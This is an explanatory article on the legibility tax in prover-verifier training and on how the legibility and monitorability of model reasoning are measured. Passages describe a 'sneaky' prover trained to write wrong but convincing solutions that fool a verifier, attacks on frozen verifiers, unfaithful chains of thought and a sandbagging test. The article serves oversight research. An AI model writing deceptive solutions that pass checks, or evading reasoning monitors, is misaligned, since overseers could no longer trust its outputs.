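# The legibility tax: the accuracy lost when AI outputs are trained to be easy to check

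## What the legibility tax is

The legibility tax is the accuracy that a language model loses when its developers train it to write solutions that are easy to check. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can tell from a solution's text whether the solution is correct. To measure the tax, researchers train two copies of the same starting model. They reward one copy, the correctness-only baseline, only for correct final answers. They reward the other copy for correct answers and also for text that a checker can judge reliably. The tax is the baseline's accuracy minus the other copy's accuracy.

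The term "legibility tax" comes from a comparison that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). According to Kim and Lee's reading of the results in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the model trained for correctness solved about 80% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the model trained for checkability solved about 60%. These are round figures from one experiment on one kind of problem, with models from the GPT-4 family.

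Some loss of accuracy may be accepted because outputs that are easy to check help people oversee models. People who rely on a model's answer but cannot work it out themselves need another reason to trust it, such as a solution in which an error would be visible. Kirchner and colleagues compare such solutions to the written opinions that society asks of its courts.

### How a right answer can come with unreadable text

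A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes each one from the text so far, so later steps can use any intermediate result it has written down. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters to write full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of their test problems. The same model solved 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer.

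Most research into the legibility tax has used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues think a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. The set suits the study of legibility because each problem has a known answer that a program can check, and because its human writers explained their working in ordinary language. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to the set, while Kim and Lee used a different enlarged version called GSM8K-Aug, so the accuracy figures in the two papers are not directly comparable.

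Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to imitate human-written solutions, and a model that imitates people tends to write as they do. Reinforcement learning removes this pressure to write like a person. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one and returns a reward, and training makes the text of the rewarded attempts more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each question, and each attempt's weight in the update was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

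Suppose that four of the sixteen attempts are right, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between fixed tags, but this term cancels if all sixteen attempts do so.) The four right attempts get the same weight even if three are lucid and the fourth restarts repeatedly and mixes two languages. The only part of the training that favours ordinary prose is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and DeepSeek kept that penalty small and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

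During training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. This small loss is related to the legibility tax but is not the same, because a chain of thought written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow. Kirchner and colleagues saw this larger problem in grade-school math, where long training for correctness alone produced solutions that were correct but largely unintelligible.

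### Provers and verifiers

To include legibility in the reward, developers have to score it many thousands of times, which is too many for people to do alone. Kirchner and colleagues therefore use a second model, the verifier, to score solutions written by the first, the prover. The verifier takes a problem and a proposed solution and outputs a score for how likely the solution is to be correct. It is usually much smaller than the prover because it is meant to stand in for a reader who could not have solved the problem unaided and has to rely on the solution as written.

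The prover's prompt sets its role as either helpful or sneaky. Training rewards it for correct, convincing solutions in the helpful role and for wrong but convincing ones in the sneaky role. "Convincing" means only that the verifier scores the solution highly. The sneaky solutions give the verifier hard examples to learn from, since a verifier that had seen only clumsy mistakes could rely on surface signs of quality. Checkability training alternates between the two models, so each learns against the latest version of the other.

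One problem in the paper by Kirchner and colleagues illustrates the difference between a sound and an unsound acceptance. Two flatmates want to paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the bill. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The rooms total 1,150 square feet, and 1,150 divided by 400 is 2.875, so they buy three gallons for $150 and pay $75 each. If the verifier accepts that solution, the acceptance is sound. A wrong solution from a later round of training follows the same steps in the same tone, but it gives the quotient as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons for $200 and concludes that each flatmate pays $100. The verifier scored it highly, which is an unsound acceptance. Every line after the division follows correctly from the one before, so to catch the error a reader has to redo the division or notice that three gallons already cover 1,200 square feet.

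Completeness and soundness, the usual terms for a verifier's two duties, come from the theory of interactive proofs, a part of computer science that studies how a limited but trusted verifier can learn from a powerful but untrusted prover. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to neural networks that answer yes-or-no questions. They called a verifier complete if some prover can always convince it of "yes" when "yes" is right, and sound if no prover can convince it of "yes" when the answer is "no". They trained one pair of networks to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When the image held no plus, the prover sent the most plausible patch it could find and the verifier rejected it.

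A mathematics problem has many possible answers, and the prover has to choose one as well as defend it, so the two later papers restate the definitions, each in a different way. Here *c* is 1 if a solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *v* is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1.

- Completeness in Kirchner and colleagues: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution has *c* = 1 and *v* = 1.
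- Completeness in Kim and Lee: on every problem where the prover's solution has *c* = 1, it also has *v* = 1.
- Soundness in both: whenever *c* = 0, *v* = 0, even for solutions written to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues require this against provers of the same model family, Kim and Lee against any solution whatever.

Suppose a prover answers 60 out of 100 problems correctly, and a verifier accepts those 60 solutions and rejects every wrong one, whoever wrote it. The pair is complete and sound by Kim and Lee's definition, but incomplete by the earlier one because 40 answers are wrong. Kim and Lee argue that a definition of checkability should not include correctness, since a model may fail on some problems and give checkable proofs on others. Their definition separates accuracy from checkability, and the legibility tax is a tradeoff between the two. But a prover that solves only one problem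 in a hundred is also complete by their definition if the verifier accepts that solution, so a claim of completeness in this sense means little without an accuracy figure.

No neural network meets any of these conditions perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues settle for a helpful prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions, and a low rate of false acceptances under a limited amount of attack. They concede that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility. One gap is that *c* depends only on the final answer. If the flatmates' solution had wrongly given the quotient as 2.5, it would still have rounded up to three gallons and $75, and the grading program would have marked it correct. Cobbe and colleagues had already noted that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and that their verifiers' training data counted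 these as correct.

### Where the name comes from

The term "tax" was already used in research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. An alignment tax is any extra burden that effort brings. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reported an early measurement for language models. It gave models of different sizes a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations with a helpful and honest assistant, then tested whether the prompt reduced their ability on language and programming tests. Small models typically did worse with the prompt. Large models performed about the same with or without it, so their alignment tax was close to zero.

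Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and later a co-author of the legibility experiment, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Performance taxes are losses of ability compared with an unaligned baseline, development taxes are the labour, computing and data that alignment requires, and time-to-deployment taxes are the delay before a finished model can go into use. By his definition, there is a performance tax on a capability whenever the aligned model scores lower on it than the unaligned model. He proposes expressing this tax as the extra computing the aligned model needs, when in use, to match the unaligned model's score. A model that must always write two attempts and keep the better one has a tax of 100%, because it uses twice the computing.

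The legibility tax is a performance tax, because accuracy is about 80% without checkability training and about 60% with it. Kirchner and colleagues cite Leike's post when they introduce the term, but the post describes only the general category and doesn't use the phrase "legibility tax". Checkability training also takes more development work and time, since it adds a second model and repeated rounds of training. The accuracy figures don't include this extra work and time.

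The size of the legibility tax, and even whether it is positive or negative, depends on the baseline. Kirchner and colleagues' checkable model was less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, but more accurate than the model from which both runs started. Someone could therefore report a negative tax by using the starting model as the baseline. The correctness-only model is a fairer baseline because it shows what the same model could have reached with no demand for legibility. Leike also argues that how much a performance tax matters depends on whether the model has to compete in a market.

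### Checking a solution without knowing how the model found it

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. Legibility concerns whether a reader can verify a solution, however the model reached it. For example, anyone can check the claim that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying, without knowing how the factors were found. Explainability concerns an account of the model's reasoning, whether that reasoning was right or wrong. Either can exist without the other. Kirchner and colleagues argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

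A legible solution can expose a mistake without revealing why the model made it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", asked separately. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, with a superficially coherent argument each time. A legible argument would let a reader find the mistake in whichever answer was false, but the reader would need a different tool to learn why the model leaned towards yes.

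Some recent work uses "legibility" to mean something closer to explanation. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) defines it as how thoroughly and precisely a model's reasoning text sets out what the model did. The paper tests this by giving weaker models part of the text and letting them finish the task. Of the twelve models tested, the highest-performing ones produced some of the least legible text by this measure. The finding resembles the legibility tax, but it compares different models, whereas the tax is the difference between two training runs of the same model.

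In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to prove it to the reader. They suspect that this lowered accuracy and that their results therefore overstate the trade-off. If a checkable solution need not record how the model found the answer, one model could solve the problem in whatever way gets the answer right, and a second could write the proof.

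## Choosing a measure of legibility

When training for legibility lowers a model's accuracy by 20 percentage points, its solutions may have become easier for people to check, or they may only look tidier. To tell which, researchers have to measure legibility as well as accuracy in both copies of the model. They can measure legibility in several ways, whose results don't always agree: timing people as they judge solutions, scoring the solutions with a trained verifier, having a weaker model continue from a partial solution, or testing whether readers can pick out the steps that mattered.

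### Timing human judges

The most direct measure is how often people can tell a right solution from a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to mark each solution true or false, and required them to guess if they hadn't finished reading. The contractors could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet, and were told to be lenient about language and concentrate on the mathematics. The researchers recorded how often the contractors were right and how long they took to reach a correct judgement.

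The solutions came from the starting model, the correctness-only baseline after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and the helpful prover at the end of each round of checkability training. For each test problem, the researchers took up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each of these models. They assigned the solutions at random but gave every contractor a balance of correct and incorrect ones from each model. Contractors' pay did not depend on their accuracy, they never learned which of their judgements were right, and they worked for no more than four hours in total, which limited both practice and fatigue. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors whose answers they could not distinguish statistically from guessing. At 45 seconds each, the judgements took at most 200 hours, which is practical for a single evaluation but not for every step of a training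 run.

The balance matters because a contractor could otherwise score well without reading the solutions. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%. A contractor who marks every solution "true" would score 80% on an ordinary sample from the first model and 60% on one from the second, so the more accurate model's solutions would seem easier to check. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, the same contractor would score 50% on both.

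To balance correct and incorrect solutions, the researchers dropped problems that had only one kind among 128 attempts, which was about a third of the problems in each round. The judges' accuracy therefore describes only problems that a model solves some of the time. As a model improves, its remaining failures tend to fall on harder problems, so anyone repeating the design should compare models on the problems kept for all of them. A balanced sample also contains more errors than people would see when using a good model, and people who expect few errors may read less carefully.

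The scoring of the judges is also flawed, because the grading program checks only final answers. The contractors had to judge the whole solution, so a contractor who rejected one for a real mistake in its steps would have been counted as wrong if the final answer was right.

In an earlier pilot, the order of presentation confounded the results. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and worked through the rounds in sequence over a month, starting with round 0. By the last round, they had a month's practice and may have been tired or bored. They judged a smaller share of the sneaky prover's solutions correctly as the rounds went on, but the pilot can't show whether this was because the prover had learned to hide its errors better or because the contractors had tired. Random assignment removed this problem in the main study, but that study left out the sneaky prover's solutions, so the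 errors in it were ones a model made while trying to be right. The flawed pilot therefore provides the only human evidence on deliberately deceptive solutions.

### Scoring solutions with a verifier

Once trained, a verifier can score many thousands of solutions with little compute. The number of correct solutions it accepts and the number of wrong ones both depend on the cutoff score for acceptance. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifiers on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that the correct one would get the higher score. Such scores rank solutions but have no natural cutoff, and the researchers relied mainly on two tests that don't need one.

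The first test measures the verifier's resistance to attack by the number of training steps a prover needs to fool it. The researchers froze the verifier and trained a separate prover solely to attack it. They counted the attack as successful once 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct solutions. They used a separate attacker because, in ordinary checkability training, the sneaky role might make slow progress only because it shares its weights with the helpful one. In one variant, the attacker's only reward was the verifier's score, and the attack counted as successful once the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

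After the first round, verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood every attack, up to the limit of 8,000 steps. Two of the three attacks could still defeat verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. These figures measure how hard it is to fool a verifier by particular methods, but they do not establish soundness. The researchers describe their attacks as far from complete.

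The second test checks whether the verifier gives its highest score to a correct solution. For an even number *n*, the researchers took *n*/2 correct and *n*/2 incorrect solutions to the same problem from the helpful prover. A verifier that scores at random succeeds half the time, however accurate the prover is. A larger *n* makes the test harder. Suppose a verifier is reliable except that it gives its highest scores to 2% of wrong solutions. With *n* = 2, it picks the correct solution 98% of the time. With *n* = 100, there are 50 wrong solutions, and the chance that none of them belongs to that 2% is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the verifier picks a wrong solution nearly two times in three. A test with large *n* can expose rare but serious weaknesses that an average would hide.

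Success in this contest rose over the rounds of checkability training. But the researchers paired each round's prover with that round's verifier, so the rise could come from clearer solutions, a better verifier, or both. Giving both models' solutions to the same verifier is a safer way to compare a checkable model with the correctness-only baseline. That verifier should have seen solutions from both models during training, because otherwise it may give the baseline low scores for an unfamiliar style.

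A verifier may also learn to recognise style instead of checking the solution. In training, most of the helpful prover's solutions are correct and most of the sneaky prover's are wrong, so a verifier can do well by spotting which role produced the text. To see how easy this was, the researchers trained a very small classifier to tell the two roles apart. By the end of the first round it could do so almost perfectly. In the last round it did little better than chance, which suggests that the later verifiers had to rely on something closer to correctness.

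Even a verifier that is hard to fool may be a poor guide to what people can check. In a variant of the training where the prover had no roles and was rewarded only by the verifier's score, the verifiers generally became harder to fool over successive rounds, but the pilot's contractors did not get significantly better at judging the resulting solutions. The fault in the pilot's ordering weakens this evidence, but claims about what people can check still need to be tested with human readers.

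### Letting a weaker model finish the work

Roytburg and colleagues test whether a weaker model can finish a stronger model's partial text, and call their measure transfer utility. They start from a chain of thought that ends in the right answer and give the weak model only the first few sentences. The weak model can write up to 1,024 more tokens before a program marks its answer. The researchers repeat the test, adding three sentences each time, until the weak model has the whole text. The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy across the cut-off points. The score is high if the weak model can finish the problem from an early fragment, and low if the strong model leaves out steps that the weak model needs.

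A second-order score describes how the useful information is distributed. For each text, the researchers find the earliest point at which the weak model gets the answer right. They then compute the entropy of these points, which measures how scattered they are, and scale it from 0 to 1. A model that always stated its answer in the first sentence would score 0, because the points would all coincide, and one whose points fell evenly from beginning to end would score 1.

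The study also includes three measures of economy:

- Length is the number of tokens or sentences.
- Redundancy is the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one, according to a program that converts sentences into vectors and compares them.
- Backtracking is the number of steps where the model abandons or reverses an approach, as counted by another language model. On a sample of 60 texts this count ranked texts much as two human annotators did, though the exact numbers often differed.

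A text can be economical without being legible. For example, "the answer is 5" is short and doesn't repeat itself or change course, but it gives a reader nothing to check.

The researchers collected 84,396 chains of thought from twelve openly available models. The models worked on 5,000 competition mathematics problems (the MATH set), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The weak models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion), which together generated around 6.4 million continuations. The researchers left out the leading proprietary models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

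The table gives average accuracy for six of the twelve models and their ranks on four measures, with 1 the best.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility (first-order) | Shortness | Low redundancy | Little backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 81% | 11 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 76% | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 70% | 1 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
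| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 70% | 3 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| OpenReasoning-32B (Nvidia) | 58% | 2 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 49% | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, but the tendency was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.39 (−1 means opposite orders and 0 means no relation). The reported margin of error is narrow, from −0.42 to −0.36, but it comes from resampling the texts with the same twelve models, so it does not show how much the correlation would change with different models. OpenAI's two models fit the paper's claim that the best performers are the least legible, but the third and fourth most accurate models rank first and third in transfer utility.

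Kimi-K2 ranks first partly because some of its fragments already contain the answer, which makes it easy for a weak model to do well. When the researchers recalculated the scores without such fragments, Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on the LSAT puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three on all three sets, so a model can have both high accuracy and high transfer utility.

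The effect of length is harder to separate out, because longer texts scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.68. When the researchers corrected for length across all three sets together, the new ranking still correlated with the old one at 0.73, but on MATH and GPQA taken separately the correlations were only 0.41 and 0.44. Transfer utility scores on those two sets may partly reflect length.

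Being able to continue a solution is also different from being able to check it. The researchers had small models monitor complete chains of thought and report whether each contained a mistake. Some mistakes were made by the model that wrote the text, while others were inserted into correct texts by a larger model and changed the answer. On MATH, texts from models with high transfer utility were easier to monitor, in that Phi-3-Mini's flags on them were more often correct. The correlation between transfer utility and the share of correct flags was about 0.9 for both kinds of error, even though Phi-3-Mini could solve only 21% of the MATH problems unaided.

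On the science questions, the relation disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Kimi-K2 ranked second for transfer utility, yet Phi-3-Mini caught none of its natural errors. GPT-OSS-20B ranked seventh, and Phi-3-Mini caught 35% of its errors, the highest share for any model tested. The researchers suggest that checking these answers takes factual knowledge that small models lack and that a chain of thought cannot supply. A weak model can continue from a stated fact without knowing whether it is true. Phi-3-Mini's judgements on this set were only slightly better than chance overall, so the differences between models deserve little weight.

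The main transfer score also excludes wrong solutions. It measures how much a correct text helps a weaker reader, which is related to completeness, but it does not measure soundness, so a model could score well and still write persuasive errors. The study did not include human readers.

### Finding the steps that mattered

People who read a model's reasoning often want to know which step led to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals this. They measured the effect of a step by restarting the model many times from just before it and from just after it. A step's importance is the change in the probability of reaching the final answer that the model originally gave:

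importance = P(same answer, restarting after the step) − P(same answer, restarting before it)

In one geometry problem, two steps began in almost the same way, by suggesting that the model might have made an error. The first left the probability unchanged, while the second, which identified a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers ran 50 restarts at each step and called a step consequential if they could be 95% confident that it moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. Their main test used mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, with its extended reasoning mode switched off. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential. The readers were other language models, not people. Some received only instructions to rate each step's importance, while others, called critics, were first trained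 on measured examples.

A reader who guessed would score about 0.02 on the area under the precision–recall curve, a standard summary score for finding rare items. Even a perfect reader could reach only about 0.6, because the measurements contain random error. The best untrained reader scored 0.065 on problems held back from the critics' training. The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right ones. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger critics rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8% to 16% in right ones.

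The trained readers recovered the consequential steps reasonably well from wrong solutions but hardly at all from correct ones. Du and colleagues warn that this gap may be partly spurious. In wrong solutions, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, and a critic can learn to pick out that step without understanding the reasoning. They also suggest that an obvious mistake may be easier to see than the step that made a correct answer possible.

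A solution can score low on this test and still be legible in the sense used here. In the flatmates' paint problem, a reader needs the line that divides 1,150 by 400 to check the bill. But if the model would almost always reach $75 from any point in its working, that line has almost no measured effect. Du and colleagues make the same point about a logical expression, where a step can be necessary to the argument and still have zero importance because the model was going to get it right anyway.

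### Matching the measure to the purpose

Timed human judgement is the appropriate measure for a claim that people can check a model's solutions. The test needs balanced samples, shown in random order, and the same problems for every model. If the solutions might be deceptive, the judges need to see deceptive ones too. A verifier is a suitable measure during training, but a prover trained for thousands of steps to convince a verifier will score well with it whether or not the prover's solutions have become clearer. The final evaluation therefore needs new attacks, a different verifier or human judges.

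Transfer utility suits a developer who wants a smaller model to continue or learn from a larger one's reasoning. For mathematics, it also gives some indication of whether a small monitor will catch errors. Length and redundancy are easy to compute and can reveal that a training run has made solutions bloated. Someone who wants to know how the model arrived at an answer should measure the effects of the steps directly, which takes many restarts per step, rather than rely on a reader's impression. Monitorability metrics suit someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

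Two measures can rank the same outputs differently because they involve different readers doing different things. OpenReasoning-32B came second for transfer utility with solutions that averaged 5,716 tokens per problem, or roughly 4,000 words. A weak model can use all of that text, but a contractor with 45 seconds would barely get past the opening. Rankings also depend on which solutions are sampled. The paint solution that miscalculates the quotient as 3.25 would lower a model's standing in any test of soundness, but it would not affect the main transfer score, which covers only correct texts. Roytburg and colleagues also compared transfer utility with scores from general-purpose reward models, which developers train to rate the quality of answers. On problems that all twelve models had solved, the two had almost no correlation from one text to the next.

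## What training for correctness alone produces

If a model trained only for correctness already writes solutions that people can check, there is no need to give up accuracy for legibility, so the baseline's text matters as well as its accuracy. The baseline in OpenAI's 2024 experiment did not write such solutions. The evidence from later reasoning models is mixed, partly because researchers have measured properties of the text other than how easily people can check it.

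### Why the text drifts

When training rewards only the final answer, a writing habit can spread either because it helps the model reach the right answer or because it happens to appear in successful attempts. DeepSeek's method weights each attempt as a whole, so it reinforces the irrelevant remarks in a successful attempt along with the useful steps.

Kirchner and colleagues used a different method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It trains a second network to predict from the text so far how much reward an attempt will earn, so it can credit some passages more than others. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explains that such prediction is difficult for long chains of thought because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. Even with perfect predictions, PPO would credit a passage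 for making success more likely, whether or not anyone could follow it.

To limit drift, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one from which training started. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate KL, take the probability of an attempt under the trained model, divide it by the probability under the reference model, take the natural logarithm, and average over the trained model's attempts.

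Training with a weak penalty can change a model's style, even though the exact maximum of this formula would preserve it. At that maximum, training would multiply the probability of every correct solution to a problem by the same factor, so a lucid one that started out ten times as probable as a garbled one would stay ten times as probable. But with a small β, a model at the maximum would also solve nearly every problem, and real models don't. They improve by finding ways of writing that raise their accuracy, and a small β penalizes an odd style only slightly.

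Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and the penalty coefficient β is 0.001. If a model switches from a clear solution to a garbled one that was a million times less probable under the reference model, the penalty rises by 0.001 times the natural logarithm of a million, or about 0.014. The switch therefore increases the total reward if it raises accuracy by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

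DeepSeek loosened this restraint further each time it replaced R1-Zero's reference model, because the penalty no longer kept the model close to the original model's prose. Kirchner and colleagues kept the starting model as the reference and used the same small coefficient for every method they compared, so the penalty's strength can't explain the accuracy gap between their two training runs.

### The correctness-only run of 2024

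Kirchner and colleagues had lightly fine-tuned the starting model for this run on mathematical texts, including proofs and derivations written by people, so it began with a human writing style that it could lose in training.

Accuracy rose steeply during training. The paper shows the rise only as a graph, but two other reports allow a rough estimate. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the experiment for general readers, the checkable model achieved half the improvement of the correctness-only model. Kim and Lee read the results as showing that the checkable model ended at about 60% and the correctness-only model at about 80%. If so, the starting model solved about 40%, and training for correctness alone would have doubled its accuracy.

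The solutions also grew longer, because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Repeating the work may have helped it catch slips, though Kirchner and colleagues did not test this, but it also gave readers more to check. A solution to the flatmates' paint problem might first count the gallons, then start again from the cost per square foot and reach a different bill. The reader would have to work out which attempt the final answer was based on. Later in training, the text became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

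At 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because solutions had reached the maximum length the researchers allowed. A solution that is cut off before it states an answer gets no credit, even if its working is good. The measured tax therefore depends on when the researchers measure the baseline. If the baseline had fallen from 80% to 70%, for example, the apparent tax for a checkable model at 60% would shrink from 20 points to 10, even though that model had not improved.

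#### What the judges could still check

In the timed study, the contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were noticeably less accurate with the baseline's solutions after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and they took longer to reach a correct judgement.

Kirchner and colleagues publish the accuracy and the times as graphs, without printed values. OpenAI gives the only figure in words, reporting in its summary that the judges made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on "less optimized" ones. It doesn't specify which versions of the model wrote these solutions. Half the solutions were wrong, so a judge who guessed would err 50% of the time. If the judges did no worse than that on the highly optimised solutions, their error rate on the less optimised ones can't have been much above 25%, which means they judged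 roughly three quarters or more of those correctly.

The times probably understate how much harder the judging became, because they cover only correct judgements and none could exceed 45 seconds. If a contractor ran out of time and guessed wrong, the judgement counted as an error but was left out of the average time.

The time limit also makes it hard to tell whether judges failed because they couldn't finish a long solution or because they couldn't follow it. Both are failures of legibility for a reader in a hurry, but limiting length might fix only the first. Giving some judges several minutes would have helped to separate the two.

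The judges' accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably. Accurate judging matters most on these problems, because a reader can safely accept most answers to problems that the model nearly always gets right. The size of the effect is uncertain because Kirchner and colleagues sorted the solutions into four groups by how often the model solved the problem, separately for each version of the model. Problems that a well-trained model often fails are likely to be harder, for people too, than those the starting model often failed. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from harder problems rather than from how the solutions were written.

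The researchers also acknowledge that they could have stopped training earlier and had a less accurate but more legible model, though they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. This matters for interpreting the tax because, if some early version of the baseline was as easy to check as the checkable model and at least as accurate, stopping there would have been an easier way to get legible solutions. The judges saw only two trained versions, so the study doesn't rule this out.

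### Whether later reasoning models show the same decline

R1-Zero is the best-known later example of a model trained this way. DeepSeek trained it on much harder problems than grade-school arithmetic and skipped the usual step of fine-tuning on human-written answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek argues in its supplement that such answers can hold a model back because they often leave out the reflection and checking it needs to learn. R1-Zero therefore began with less training in human-style solutions than OpenAI's model, and its chains of thought were also hard to read.

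The same supplement suggests that R1-Zero may have mixed languages because DeepSeek had trained the underlying model mostly on Chinese and English text. The model could continue a line of reasoning in either language, and the reward for R1-Zero did not favor staying in one.

R1-Zero's poor readability makes it less likely that the 2024 result was specific to one model or to easy problems. But poor readability doesn't measure how often readers would mistake a wrong solution for a right one. Someone who reads both languages might easily check a solution that mixes them.

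#### The evidence on monitorability

Training for correctness can also improve reasoning text. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured monitorability, which concerns how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. They trained two small models for 800 steps, rewarding only accuracy and correct format. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They trained separate copies on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following tasks or mixtures of these.

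In the main tests, the researchers inserted hints into questions, and a monitor, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, read the chain of thought for signs of the hints' influence. The score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 70% and clears 80% scores 0.56. One that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

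The table shows the average change in this score for the two models. The early gain is the largest improvement over the starting model in the first 300 steps, and the later change is measured from that peak.

| Training data | Early gain (steps 0–300) | Later change (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction-following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
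| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Every kind of data produced an early gain in monitorability on average, and most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. The early gains are somewhat overstated, because the best of several noisy scores tends to exceed the starting score even if nothing has changed. Monitorability also fell in some cases. Training on science made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code and on a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

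The choice of data could matter more than further training of the same kind. Xiong and colleagues trained the models for 600 steps on everything except instruction-following, then for another 600 steps on instruction-following alone. Qwen3-4B then reached a peak score of 0.639, compared with 0.542 without instruction-following training. The smaller model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420.

Accuracy predicted monitorability poorly. It rose in most runs, but its correlation with the monitoring score was weak and changed sign between models and subjects. In mathematics, for example, the correlation was positive for the smaller model and negative for Qwen3-4B.

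Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform outputs and greater attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers depended more on the written reasoning. A model that pays more attention to the prompt might mention a hint more often, which would raise the monitoring score without making the solution easier to check.

#### Why these gains do not contradict the 2024 result

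The monitor in this study looks for the influence of a hint, while a judge of legibility has to decide whether a solution is correct. A model could state in its chain of thought that it is following a hint and then write algebra that nobody can follow, which would make the reasoning easy to monitor but almost impossible to check. The monitor was also larger than both models whose reasoning it read, with eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, whereas legibility concerns a reader weaker than the writer.

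The two experiments also started from different points. Both small models had learned to write long chains of thought before Xiong and colleagues began, so the baseline included any damage that earlier training had done to their legibility. OpenAI started with a model that had recently learned from human derivations and trained it for ten times as many steps, although a step may not represent the same amount of training in both experiments.

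Two of the findings do resemble the 2024 run. Letting the models write longer texts during training could reduce the gain in monitorability even when it improved performance. Monitoring scores were also lower on harder test problems, much as OpenAI's judges had the most trouble where the model was unreliable. These parallels suggest that long reasoning on difficult problems deserves particular attention, but only a test in which weaker readers judge correctness could show whether legibility declines in current reasoning models as it did in the 2024 run.

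### Drift and concealment

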